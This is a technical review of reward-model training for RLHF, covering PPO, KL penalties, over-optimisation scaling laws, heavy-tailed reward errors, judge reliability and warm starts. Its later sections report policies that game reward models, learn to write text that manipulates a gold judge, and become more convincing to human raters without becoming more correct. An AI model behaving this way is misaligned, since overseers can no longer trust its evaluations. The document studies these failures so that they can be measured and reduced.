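# Improving the reward model before PPO in language-model RLHF: warm starts, ensembles and over-optimisation

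## How the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty fit together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, which is different from answering a question well. Nobody has a formula for a good answer that a training program could optimise, but people can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF uses many such choices to build a numerical score for responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions.

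The score comes from a second neural network, the reward model. Developers fit it to a limited number of human choices, so it is wrong about some responses, and reinforcement learning cannot distinguish a correct high score from a mistaken one. Much research therefore aims to improve the reward model before reinforcement learning begins.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate examples that people wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used Reddit posts and the short summaries their posters had added. Later stages reuse the fine-tuned model in several ways. One copy becomes the policy, the language model that reinforcement learning will change. Another copy stays frozen as the reference policy, and developers use it to measure how far the policy has drifted.

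Next, existing models generate several responses to the same prompt, and people choose the better of two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and their training set still took thousands of hours to label. The labels are also noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

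The reward model usually begins as another copy of the supervised model. Developers add a small, randomly initialised output layer that gives one number for the whole response, and train the network on the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to increase that number, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in the work relevant here. InstructGPT used the same method on broader tasks. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives its scale as about 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

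### How comparisons become a score

Labellers never supply scores, only choices, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response $y_w$ the score $r(x, y_w)$ and response $y_l$ the score $r(x, y_l)$ for the same prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is

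$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 2.0 and the other a score of 1.0. The difference of 1.0 gives the labeller's choice a predicted probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the labeller had chosen the lower-scoring response, the probability of that choice would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313, so training on the pair would have changed the scores much more.

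Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0, because comparisons can identify only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the finished reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The arbitrary zero point does little harm with a single reward model, but anyone who combines scores from several has to account for it.

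In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Reddit summarisation pipeline with openly available Pythia models. Their reward models matched the human choice on 62.8% of validation pairs at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. Label noise explains some of the remaining disagreement, but not all of it, since the larger models did better on the same pairs.

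### What PPO does with the score

In each round of PPO, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates from each partial response how much reward is still to come. PPO then makes tokens (words or pieces of words) more likely if they led to a better result than this estimate, and less likely if they led to a worse one.

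Generating responses is slow, so PPO takes several training steps on each batch. These steps could move the policy too far on stale data, so PPO limits them by clipping. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once a favourable token's ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2, the token stops contributing to the update. Training keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the value function, the reference policy and the reward model.

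Clipping limits movement within one batch. Many small steps in the same direction can still carry the policy a long way, and a separate device, the KL penalty, acts on that total. The reward that PPO maximises is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when the policy makes a response more likely than the reference policy does. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a measure of drift in units called nats.

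Suppose a response has a score of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 30. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is still 1.7. At $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty is 6.0 and the reward drops to −4.0, so PPO will tend to make the response less likely even though the reward model scored it well. A log-ratio of 30 means the policy gives the response about ten trillion times the probability that the reference policy does. In a 48-token summary, this only requires each token to be about 1.9 times as likely on average.

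Developers now mostly fix $\beta$ in advance; Huang and colleagues used 0.05. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, that the first RLHF work on language models instead chose a target KL and adjusted $\beta$ during training. If the KL exceeded the target by 20% or more, $\beta$ rose by 2% at that step. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at about the same distance from the reference policy, which helps when comparing two reward models.

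### Why the penalty does not repair the reward model

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and stops the policy from producing text too unlike the reward model's training data. The log-ratio depends only on the two policies' probabilities, not on whether a score is right, so the penalty is the same for a real improvement as for an exploited error if the drift is the same.

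The mathematics makes this precise. If training ran all the way to the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, the resulting policy would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing the right-hand side by its total over all responses makes the probabilities add up to one. Imagine two summaries that are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and a reward model that scores the longer one 0.5 higher for no good reason. At $\beta = 0.2$ the ideal policy writes the longer summary about 12 times as often as the shorter. At $\beta = 0.05$ the figure is about 22,000. Raising $\beta$ does shrink the effect of the error, but it weakens the effect of every correct score difference in the same way. (Real PPO runs stop short of this ideal policy, so the actual distortion is usually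 smaller.)

The preference for length in that example is realistic. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

### Distribution shift and over-optimisation

A reward model learns from responses written by one set of policies. PPO then changes the policy, so the reward model must score responses from a policy that did not exist when the labellers made their comparisons. This mismatch is called distribution shift. Stiennon and colleagues described their comparisons as coming from a relatively narrow range of summaries, and Huang and colleagues found signs that such narrowness can reduce a reward model's accuracy on other responses. In the Reddit data, the training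 comparisons cover 47 distinct pairings of policies, while the validation comparisons cover 241. Across batches of the validation data, the 1-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy ranged from 50.8%, about what guessing would achieve, to 77.1%.

PPO also makes the reward model's errors more harmful than they would be on random unfamiliar text, because among the responses the reward model misjudges, training moves the policy towards those it scores too high. This leads to over-optimisation, where further training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they asked labellers to rate summaries from policies trained with progressively weaker KL penalties. The summaries improved at first, then got worse as the penalty weakened further.

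Two of Huang and colleagues' runs at 1 billion parameters show the same failure with the penalty switched on. The policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.05$, a drift of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, yet both runs ended with a higher penalised reward, the quantity PPO maximises, than the others. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy had started running whole sentences together without spaces.

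The reward model in those runs was weak from the start. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, against 73% and 77% for the two larger reward models, and Huang and colleagues reported this kind of collapse only at the smallest size. If a better reward model protects against over-optimisation, that would explain this pattern. But the policy grew along with the reward model, so we cannot tell from this experiment which made the difference.

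### Two meanings of sample efficiency

Researchers working on reward models often claim better sample efficiency, which can mean two different things. Label efficiency is higher when the reward model needs fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy. Rollout efficiency is higher when PPO needs fewer generated responses, or rollouts, to improve the policy by a given amount.

Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on 92,858 comparisons, then had PPO generate 1,000,000 responses, going through the 116,722 training prompts more than eight times. Collecting comparisons takes human time, whereas generating responses takes computing time. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

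Adding labels improves the reward model's accuracy slowly. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, with 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1%. At that rate, eight times as many labels adds a little over 3%. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8% without extra labels.

Starting the reward model from better weights may reduce the number of comparisons needed without changing how many responses PPO has to generate. But developers commonly copy the reward model's weights into the value function before PPO starts, and this is one direct way the reward model can improve rollout efficiency. Huang and colleagues did this, arguing that it gives the policy better updates early in training.

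### Best-of-n as a stand-in for PPO

PPO takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, so many experiments on reward models replace it with best-of-n, which samples $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest, without training the policy. Raising $n$ optimises harder against the reward model, much as a longer PPO run would. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by the reward models did, and at a much lower level of quality.

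Best-of-n also has a drift that one can calculate without measuring anything:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula follows from ranking every possible response by its score. Each response has a position $u$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. Any of the $n$ samples can be the best, and the other $n-1$ must then score lower, so the best sample's position has density $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density is $\log n$ plus $n-1$ times the average of $\log u$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, which gives the formula. This assumes that no two responses tie; with ties the true drift is smaller.

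Best-of-n sampling produces a small KL divergence from the reference policy, at 0.64 nats for best of 4, 1.84 for best of 16 and 5.9 for best of 1,000. Reaching 50 nats, as the milder of Huang and colleagues' two failed runs did, would take around $10^{22}$ samples per prompt. Best-of-n can also choose only among responses the reference policy already writes with some regularity, and a well-trained summariser will almost never produce a paragraph without spaces. Best-of-n is therefore a real test of a reward model, but an easier one than PPO.

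### GRPO and practice in 2026

Much recent work replaces PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but drops the value function. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With scores of 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The KL penalty, if used, is normally part of the training loss rather than the reward. Doubling all of a reward model's scores therefore leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, whereas in PPO it halves the relative weight of the penalty. This is one reason results from one algorithm may not hold for the other.

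GRPO is now more widely used than PPO, at least where training methods are public. In *Lecture 3* of the same course, Lambert calls it the "go-to algorithm" for reinforcement learning on language models, though he still lists PPO as popular for general RLHF. Hugging Face's training library, which has three million downloads a month, includes GRPO among the stable methods in its March release, *TRL v1.0* (2026), while the *TRL* documentation marks PPO as experimental. Other libraries, such as OpenRLHF and veRL, support both. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish full training recipes, so it is unknown how widely they use PPO.

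Part of the change is in the source of the reward. GRPO spread with reasoning models, which train largely on mathematics and code. A program can check the answers there, so no learned reward model is needed. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the path from InstructGPT's PPO in 2022 to DeepSeek-R1's large-scale GRPO in 2025, and on to 2026 recipes that train specialist models and merge them into one. Some of the newest recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the KL penalty. Learned reward models are still used where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek-R1's last training stage, for example, combined checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

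## Measuring whether PPO has over-optimised the reward model

Detecting over-optimisation requires a second measure of quality that PPO is not optimising, because the reward model's own score does not reveal it. Stiennon and colleagues used human ratings, but tracking quality throughout training this way requires new ratings at every checkpoint of every run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. Later work, including the experiments on reward-model ensembles, has reused their design.

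### An experiment with a known true reward

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, in place of human labellers. They generated pairs of responses to the same prompts with a policy and always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 comparisons this way and kept a tenth for validation. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Like ordinary reward models, the proxies were trained only on which response was preferred, not on the gold scores.

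Next, they optimised a policy against each proxy, using PPO in some experiments and best-of-n in others. At many points during optimisation, they scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model and plotted the two averages against the KL from the starting policy. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

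In one best-of-n example, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response it scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single prompt are erratic (at 30,000 samples the gold score for this one was back up to 0.55), so the curves average over many prompts.

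In a plot of the proxy and gold scores, the sign of over-optimisation is the point where the gold curve flattens or turns down. A proxy score above the gold score is not enough. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for favourable noise, so the gold score keeps rising, but half as fast as the proxy score. Such noise would not explain the observed falls in the gold score, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to distribution shift.

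### The fitted curves

With $d$ as the square root of the KL, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The fitted coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the proxy's errors offset that improvement.

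The RL curve peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Substituting this into the formula gives a gold score of $\beta d$ at the peak. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = e^{1.5} = 4.48$, a KL of about 20, with a gold score of 1.8. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.3, the peak moves to a KL of about 106 and the gold score there rises to 3.1. At a KL of 106, the policy trained on the weaker reward model would have dropped back to 0.7, and by a KL of 148 it would have lost its whole gain. Because $\beta$ appears in the exponent that determines the peak's position, a modest improvement in the reward model can make a long PPO run much safer.

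Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The RL formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot describe the very start of training, although the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold reward. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the logarithmic form.

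KL is a poor scale for comparing algorithms. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to ruin it, since a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher gold peak. (Some work on repeated retraining compares the distributions of proxy and gold scores directly.)

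### What moves the peak

The size of the proxy reward model had the clearest effect. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, the same value of $\alpha$ fitted PPO at every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. With a larger proxy, the peak therefore came later and was higher, as in the worked example.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients did not follow a simple pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass this threshold. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a validation loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686 and four passes reached 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons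 reached 0.655. These proxy reward models started from ordinary GPT-3 weights, so the threshold may be lower for a reward model that has already trained on related preferences.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Huang and colleagues had increased the policy and reward model sizes together, and only the smallest pair collapsed, so their experiment could not show which of the two was responsible. Gao and colleagues varied the sizes separately, and their results suggest that the reward model was responsible, though they tried only two policy sizes.

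### What the KL penalty does to the curve

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on the policy's KL from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, with the same gold score that the unpenalised run had at that KL. At any given KL, the penalised policy had a higher proxy score but no better gold score. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings.

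Stopping early is still valuable when the gold reward curve is unavailable. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) compare a KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied responses without using a reference policy. They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries with RLOO, which, like GRPO, has no value function. At 2.8 billion parameters, the runs with a KL penalty stayed stable, whereas the entropy runs over-optimised even at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower. They ran each setting only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

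Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies with GRPO and found that adding a KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a variant of GRPO and got better results by penalising the size of the policy's gradient instead. They argue that exploitable errors are often narrow spikes in the reward, and that a large gradient suggests the policy is climbing one. Their theory assumes continuous actions rather than words, and the gradient penalty does not protect against an error that covers a broad region, such as a general preference for length.

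### How the number of labels limits the gain

Gao and colleagues did not find a formula linking the amount of preference data to the safe amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. If the policy may drift by at most $K$ nats and has $M$ comparisons to learn from, its average gain over the reference policy satisfies

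$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof finds one limit from the KL and another from the labels, and the smaller of the two applies. For the KL limit, let $R$ be the gold reward of the chosen response. A general inequality about KL divergence says that, for any positive number $t$,

$$t \times \text{gain} \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(R - \mu)}\big].$$

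The reference policy's choice is independent of the rewards, so under it $R$ is a normal variable and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives the bound $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The $M$ labelled comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The policy has no information about any others, so choosing one of them yields $\mu$ on average. About $2pM$ of the labelled responses suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. A calculation like the previous one, allowing for the varying number of suitable responses, gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ on the average gain over $\mu$.

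This ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With $p = 1$, the most generous case, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.9\sigma$ and 100,000 allow $4.9\sigma$, so a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by about 27%. The largest KL worth using rises from 7.6 to 12.2 nats. PPO uses KL much less efficiently than the ideal policy in the proof, so these figures are not suitable as stopping points for it.

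The theorem also describes an upper bound that levels off, rather than a score that falls. If the proxy gave each response its expected gold reward given the labels, the chosen responses would have equal average proxy and gold scores, and more optimisation would never lower the average gold score. A real reward model does not achieve this, but better training can bring it closer without new labels. A warm start may do more than that, because the theorem assumes that all information about the rewards comes from the $M$ comparisons.

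To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each one reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$. Across all proxy sizes, with and without label noise, the $R^2$ for $\sqrt{\log M}$ ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. These results are good evidence that returns to labelling shrink quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root, because plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well with noiseless labels ($R^2 = 0.990$) and slightly better with noisy ones.

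These tests used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, which is a KL of 8.0 nats, and policy tilting, which reweights a fixed pool of sampled responses towards those the proxy scores highly. Neither method trains a policy, and both are easier tests of a reward model than PPO, which can drift much further. The independence assumption is also severe. In the model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a real reward model has to generalise to new ones.

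### When rare errors are very large

The bound on the gain from KL assumed that gold rewards follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Extreme values may be more common among the proxy's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and considers errors with a heavy tail, meaning that large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. It proves that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average score, at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, with no real improvement in quality.

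A policy can raise its average reward-model score substantially, with little KL divergence from the reference policy, by occasionally writing a response that the reward model wildly overrates and otherwise writing its usual ones. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such scores once in a hundred responses raises its average score by more than 10, with a KL of only about 0.15 nats. At a penalty strength of 0.05, the KL penalty is less than 0.01. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gives a similar gain with a KL of about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, a gain of 10 would require about 10 nats at either threshold. Whether a KL penalty can contain an error thus depends on how the reward model's largest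 mistakes are distributed, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that distribution.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have this problem. Scores from a 1.4-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model mostly looked close to normally distributed on sampled text. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. PPO is also a kind of search, and a stronger search than theirs might still find worse errors.

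Light-tailed errors alone do not prevent over-optimisation either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty keeps improving quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but independence probably fails in practice. For example, if a reward model is accurate on very good and very bad responses but noisy on mediocre ones, its highest scores will mostly go to mediocre responses that it happens to overrate, even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues saw to this kind of dependence.

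One remedy is to cap the reward so that no single response can receive a huge one. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the Bradley–Terry probability, between 0 and 1, that the response beats a reference response. This removes the heavy tail but doesn't change how the reward model ranks any two responses, so its ranking errors remain.

### How other yardsticks mislead

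Only synthetic experiments have a gold reward. In other PPO runs, the closest substitute is a held-out reward model, which PPO does not optimise. It takes little compute and can score every checkpoint. But it may make the same mistakes as the reward model used in training, especially if the two share a base model or training data. If it does, both scores rise while quality falls.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 fine-tuned on Reddit stories ranked by votes, agreed with 79% of held-out vote rankings. They used smaller Qwen3 judges to train story-writing policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs for the judge to compare. Some judges answered immediately and others reasoned first. In seven of eight settings, the gold model, which also answers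 immediately, gave the higher peak score to policies trained with the immediate judges. In two of these settings, another judge preferred those policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated checkpoint trained with the immediate judge began with the same line. The 79% agreement, measured on stories written by people, did not reveal this.

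A prompted judge is a general language model asked to compare or grade responses. It has usually not been trained on the reward model's comparisons, so it should share fewer of the reward model's errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists other faults, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and a preference for style over substance and for the judge's own writing. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a judge's standards can shift from one pair of answers to the next, and that writing a fixed rubric for each question substantially reduces the problem. Randomising the order of the answers deals with position bias. The preference for style is harder to correct, because a policy that has learned to get high rewards with long, confident answers may score well with the judge for the same reason.

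Optimisation can turn such weaknesses into complete failures. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes policies that were trained against a judge with no reference answer to check and learned to produce plausible errors that the judge accepted. Liu, Yu and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated the gold-reward design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller Qwen3 judges as proxies. Policies trained with judges that did not reason over-optimised in the familiar way, and larger judges only delayed this. With judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score kept rising to the end, but the policies had learned to write text that manipulated the gold judge instead of answering the request. This was clear from reading the outputs, whereas a plot of the gold score would have looked like success. One of these policies also won about 90%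 of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, although OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two judges are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once policies could manipulate the gold judge in this way.

Human raters are the usual last resort, but RLHF can make them less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks but were more convincing. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. If the raters had only been asked which model they preferred, the RLHF models would probably have looked like an improvement. Wen and colleagues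 could distinguish correct answers from convincing ones because both tasks have known correct answers. It is therefore worth including some checkable questions in the evaluation, even when PPO is training for something that no program can check.

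## Choosing the reward model's starting weights

Gao and colleagues' reward models started from ordinary GPT-3 weights, so they had to learn everything from the comparisons, including how to spot an off-topic answer and what the labellers preferred. Whether an answer is off-topic doesn't depend on the labellers, so a developer can train that skill on cheaper data before paying for any comparisons. Starting from weights already trained for such skills is called a warm start.

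### Five places to start

Most of a reward model's weights are in its body, the large network beneath the output layer (the scoring head). Developers can take the starting weights from five main sources.

| Starting weights | What earlier training supplies | Scoring head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pretrained model | Language and general knowledge | Random |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | Also the format of the task and examples of good responses | Random |
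| Instruction-tuned model | Also practice on a wide range of requests, often with some preference training | Random |
| Model pretrained on preferences | Which of two texts large groups of people tended to favour | Already trained |
| Existing reward model | An earlier set of preference labels, and the errors learned from them | Already trained |

Huang and colleagues start from the supervised model and draw each weight in the head from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the body's output. If those values are around 1 in size, the $d$ random products add up to a score with a standard deviation of about 1. Their trained models' scores had standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9, so an untrained head already spreads its scores quite widely, but the differences don't reflect response quality. With $d = 4{,}096$, the head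 has only about four thousand of the network's billions of weights. A warm start therefore helps mainly through the body. The better the body's output already separates good responses from bad, the fewer comparisons the head needs to learn to score them.

Recent open work often starts the reward model from an instruction-tuned model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built NVIDIA's reward models on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Changing only the comparison data moved accuracy between 73.5% and 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can tell correct responses from subtly wrong ones. The comparisons therefore still matter when the starting weights are good. The same weights failed as a start for a generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving a score. The team succeeded only after switching to a related model that had learned to reason before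 answering.

Starting from a finished reward model saves the most work, but it also brings in that model's mistakes. *IsoVRBench* (2026) gives an example from video. VideoReward, a released reward model trained on human preferences, had learned a shortcut: it rated the two video generators in its training data above their human win rates, and two unfamiliar generators below theirs. One of the new reward models in *IsoVRBench* starts from VideoReward's weights, and so starts with that shortcut. Another starts from a general vision-language model and uses no human preference labels. It beat VideoReward on the benchmark with the unfamiliar generators, by 60.1 to 56.3, and trailed it on three others. (A team that carries its own reward model from one round of RLHF to the next takes a similar risk.)

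### Preference-model pretraining

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a training stage called preference-model pretraining between ordinary language-model pretraining and fine-tuning on human comparisons. The new stage used millions of pairs, all from public websites, while the fine-tuning datasets had thousands to tens of thousands.

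Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs. Each answer's score was $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Two answers to the same question formed a pair if their scores differed. An answer with 7 upvotes would not form a pair with an accepted answer with 3 upvotes, because both score 3. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and the comment with more upvotes counted as better. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored text counted as better. None of the three sources included judgments of an AI assistant.

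Askell and colleagues then turned each ranked pair into two good/bad pairs. Suppose answer A beat answer B. Ranked pretraining would teach the model to score A above B. The binary version teaches it to score A higher with the label "good" in front than with "bad", and B higher with "bad" than with "good". The model learns which label suits each text without having to compare A with B.

After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models with binary pretraining were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than models with ranked pretraining. After 5,000 pairs the advantage was about 2 points. The results varied a good deal between datasets. Binary pretraining's advantage surprised some of the team, since reward models are used to rank texts. Their explanation is that ranked pretraining teaches the model a detailed ordering of texts. If that ordering conflicts with the one the labellers want,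 fine-tuning has to correct it.

Researchers used an invented ranking of 676 symbols to test how a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning preferences affects a reward model. They pretrained models on copies of the ranking with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned each on the original. Models needed more fine-tuning data as the number of swaps rose, and beyond some point pretraining was worse than no pretraining. Binary pretraining, which only separated the top half of the ranking from the bottom half, did about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled ranking. It therefore limits the risk for a developer who can't tell in advance how well forum votes match the labellers' preferences.

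The training loss also needed a second part:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{language}},$$

where the first term is the usual comparison loss and the second trains the model to predict the text of the better sample, word by word. With the preference term alone, pretraining helped when fine-tuning data was very scarce, but with more data the model fell behind one that had skipped the stage. The language term alone made little difference. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on preferences learns trivial cues, such as length or word frequency, and that predicting text forces it to keep richer features.

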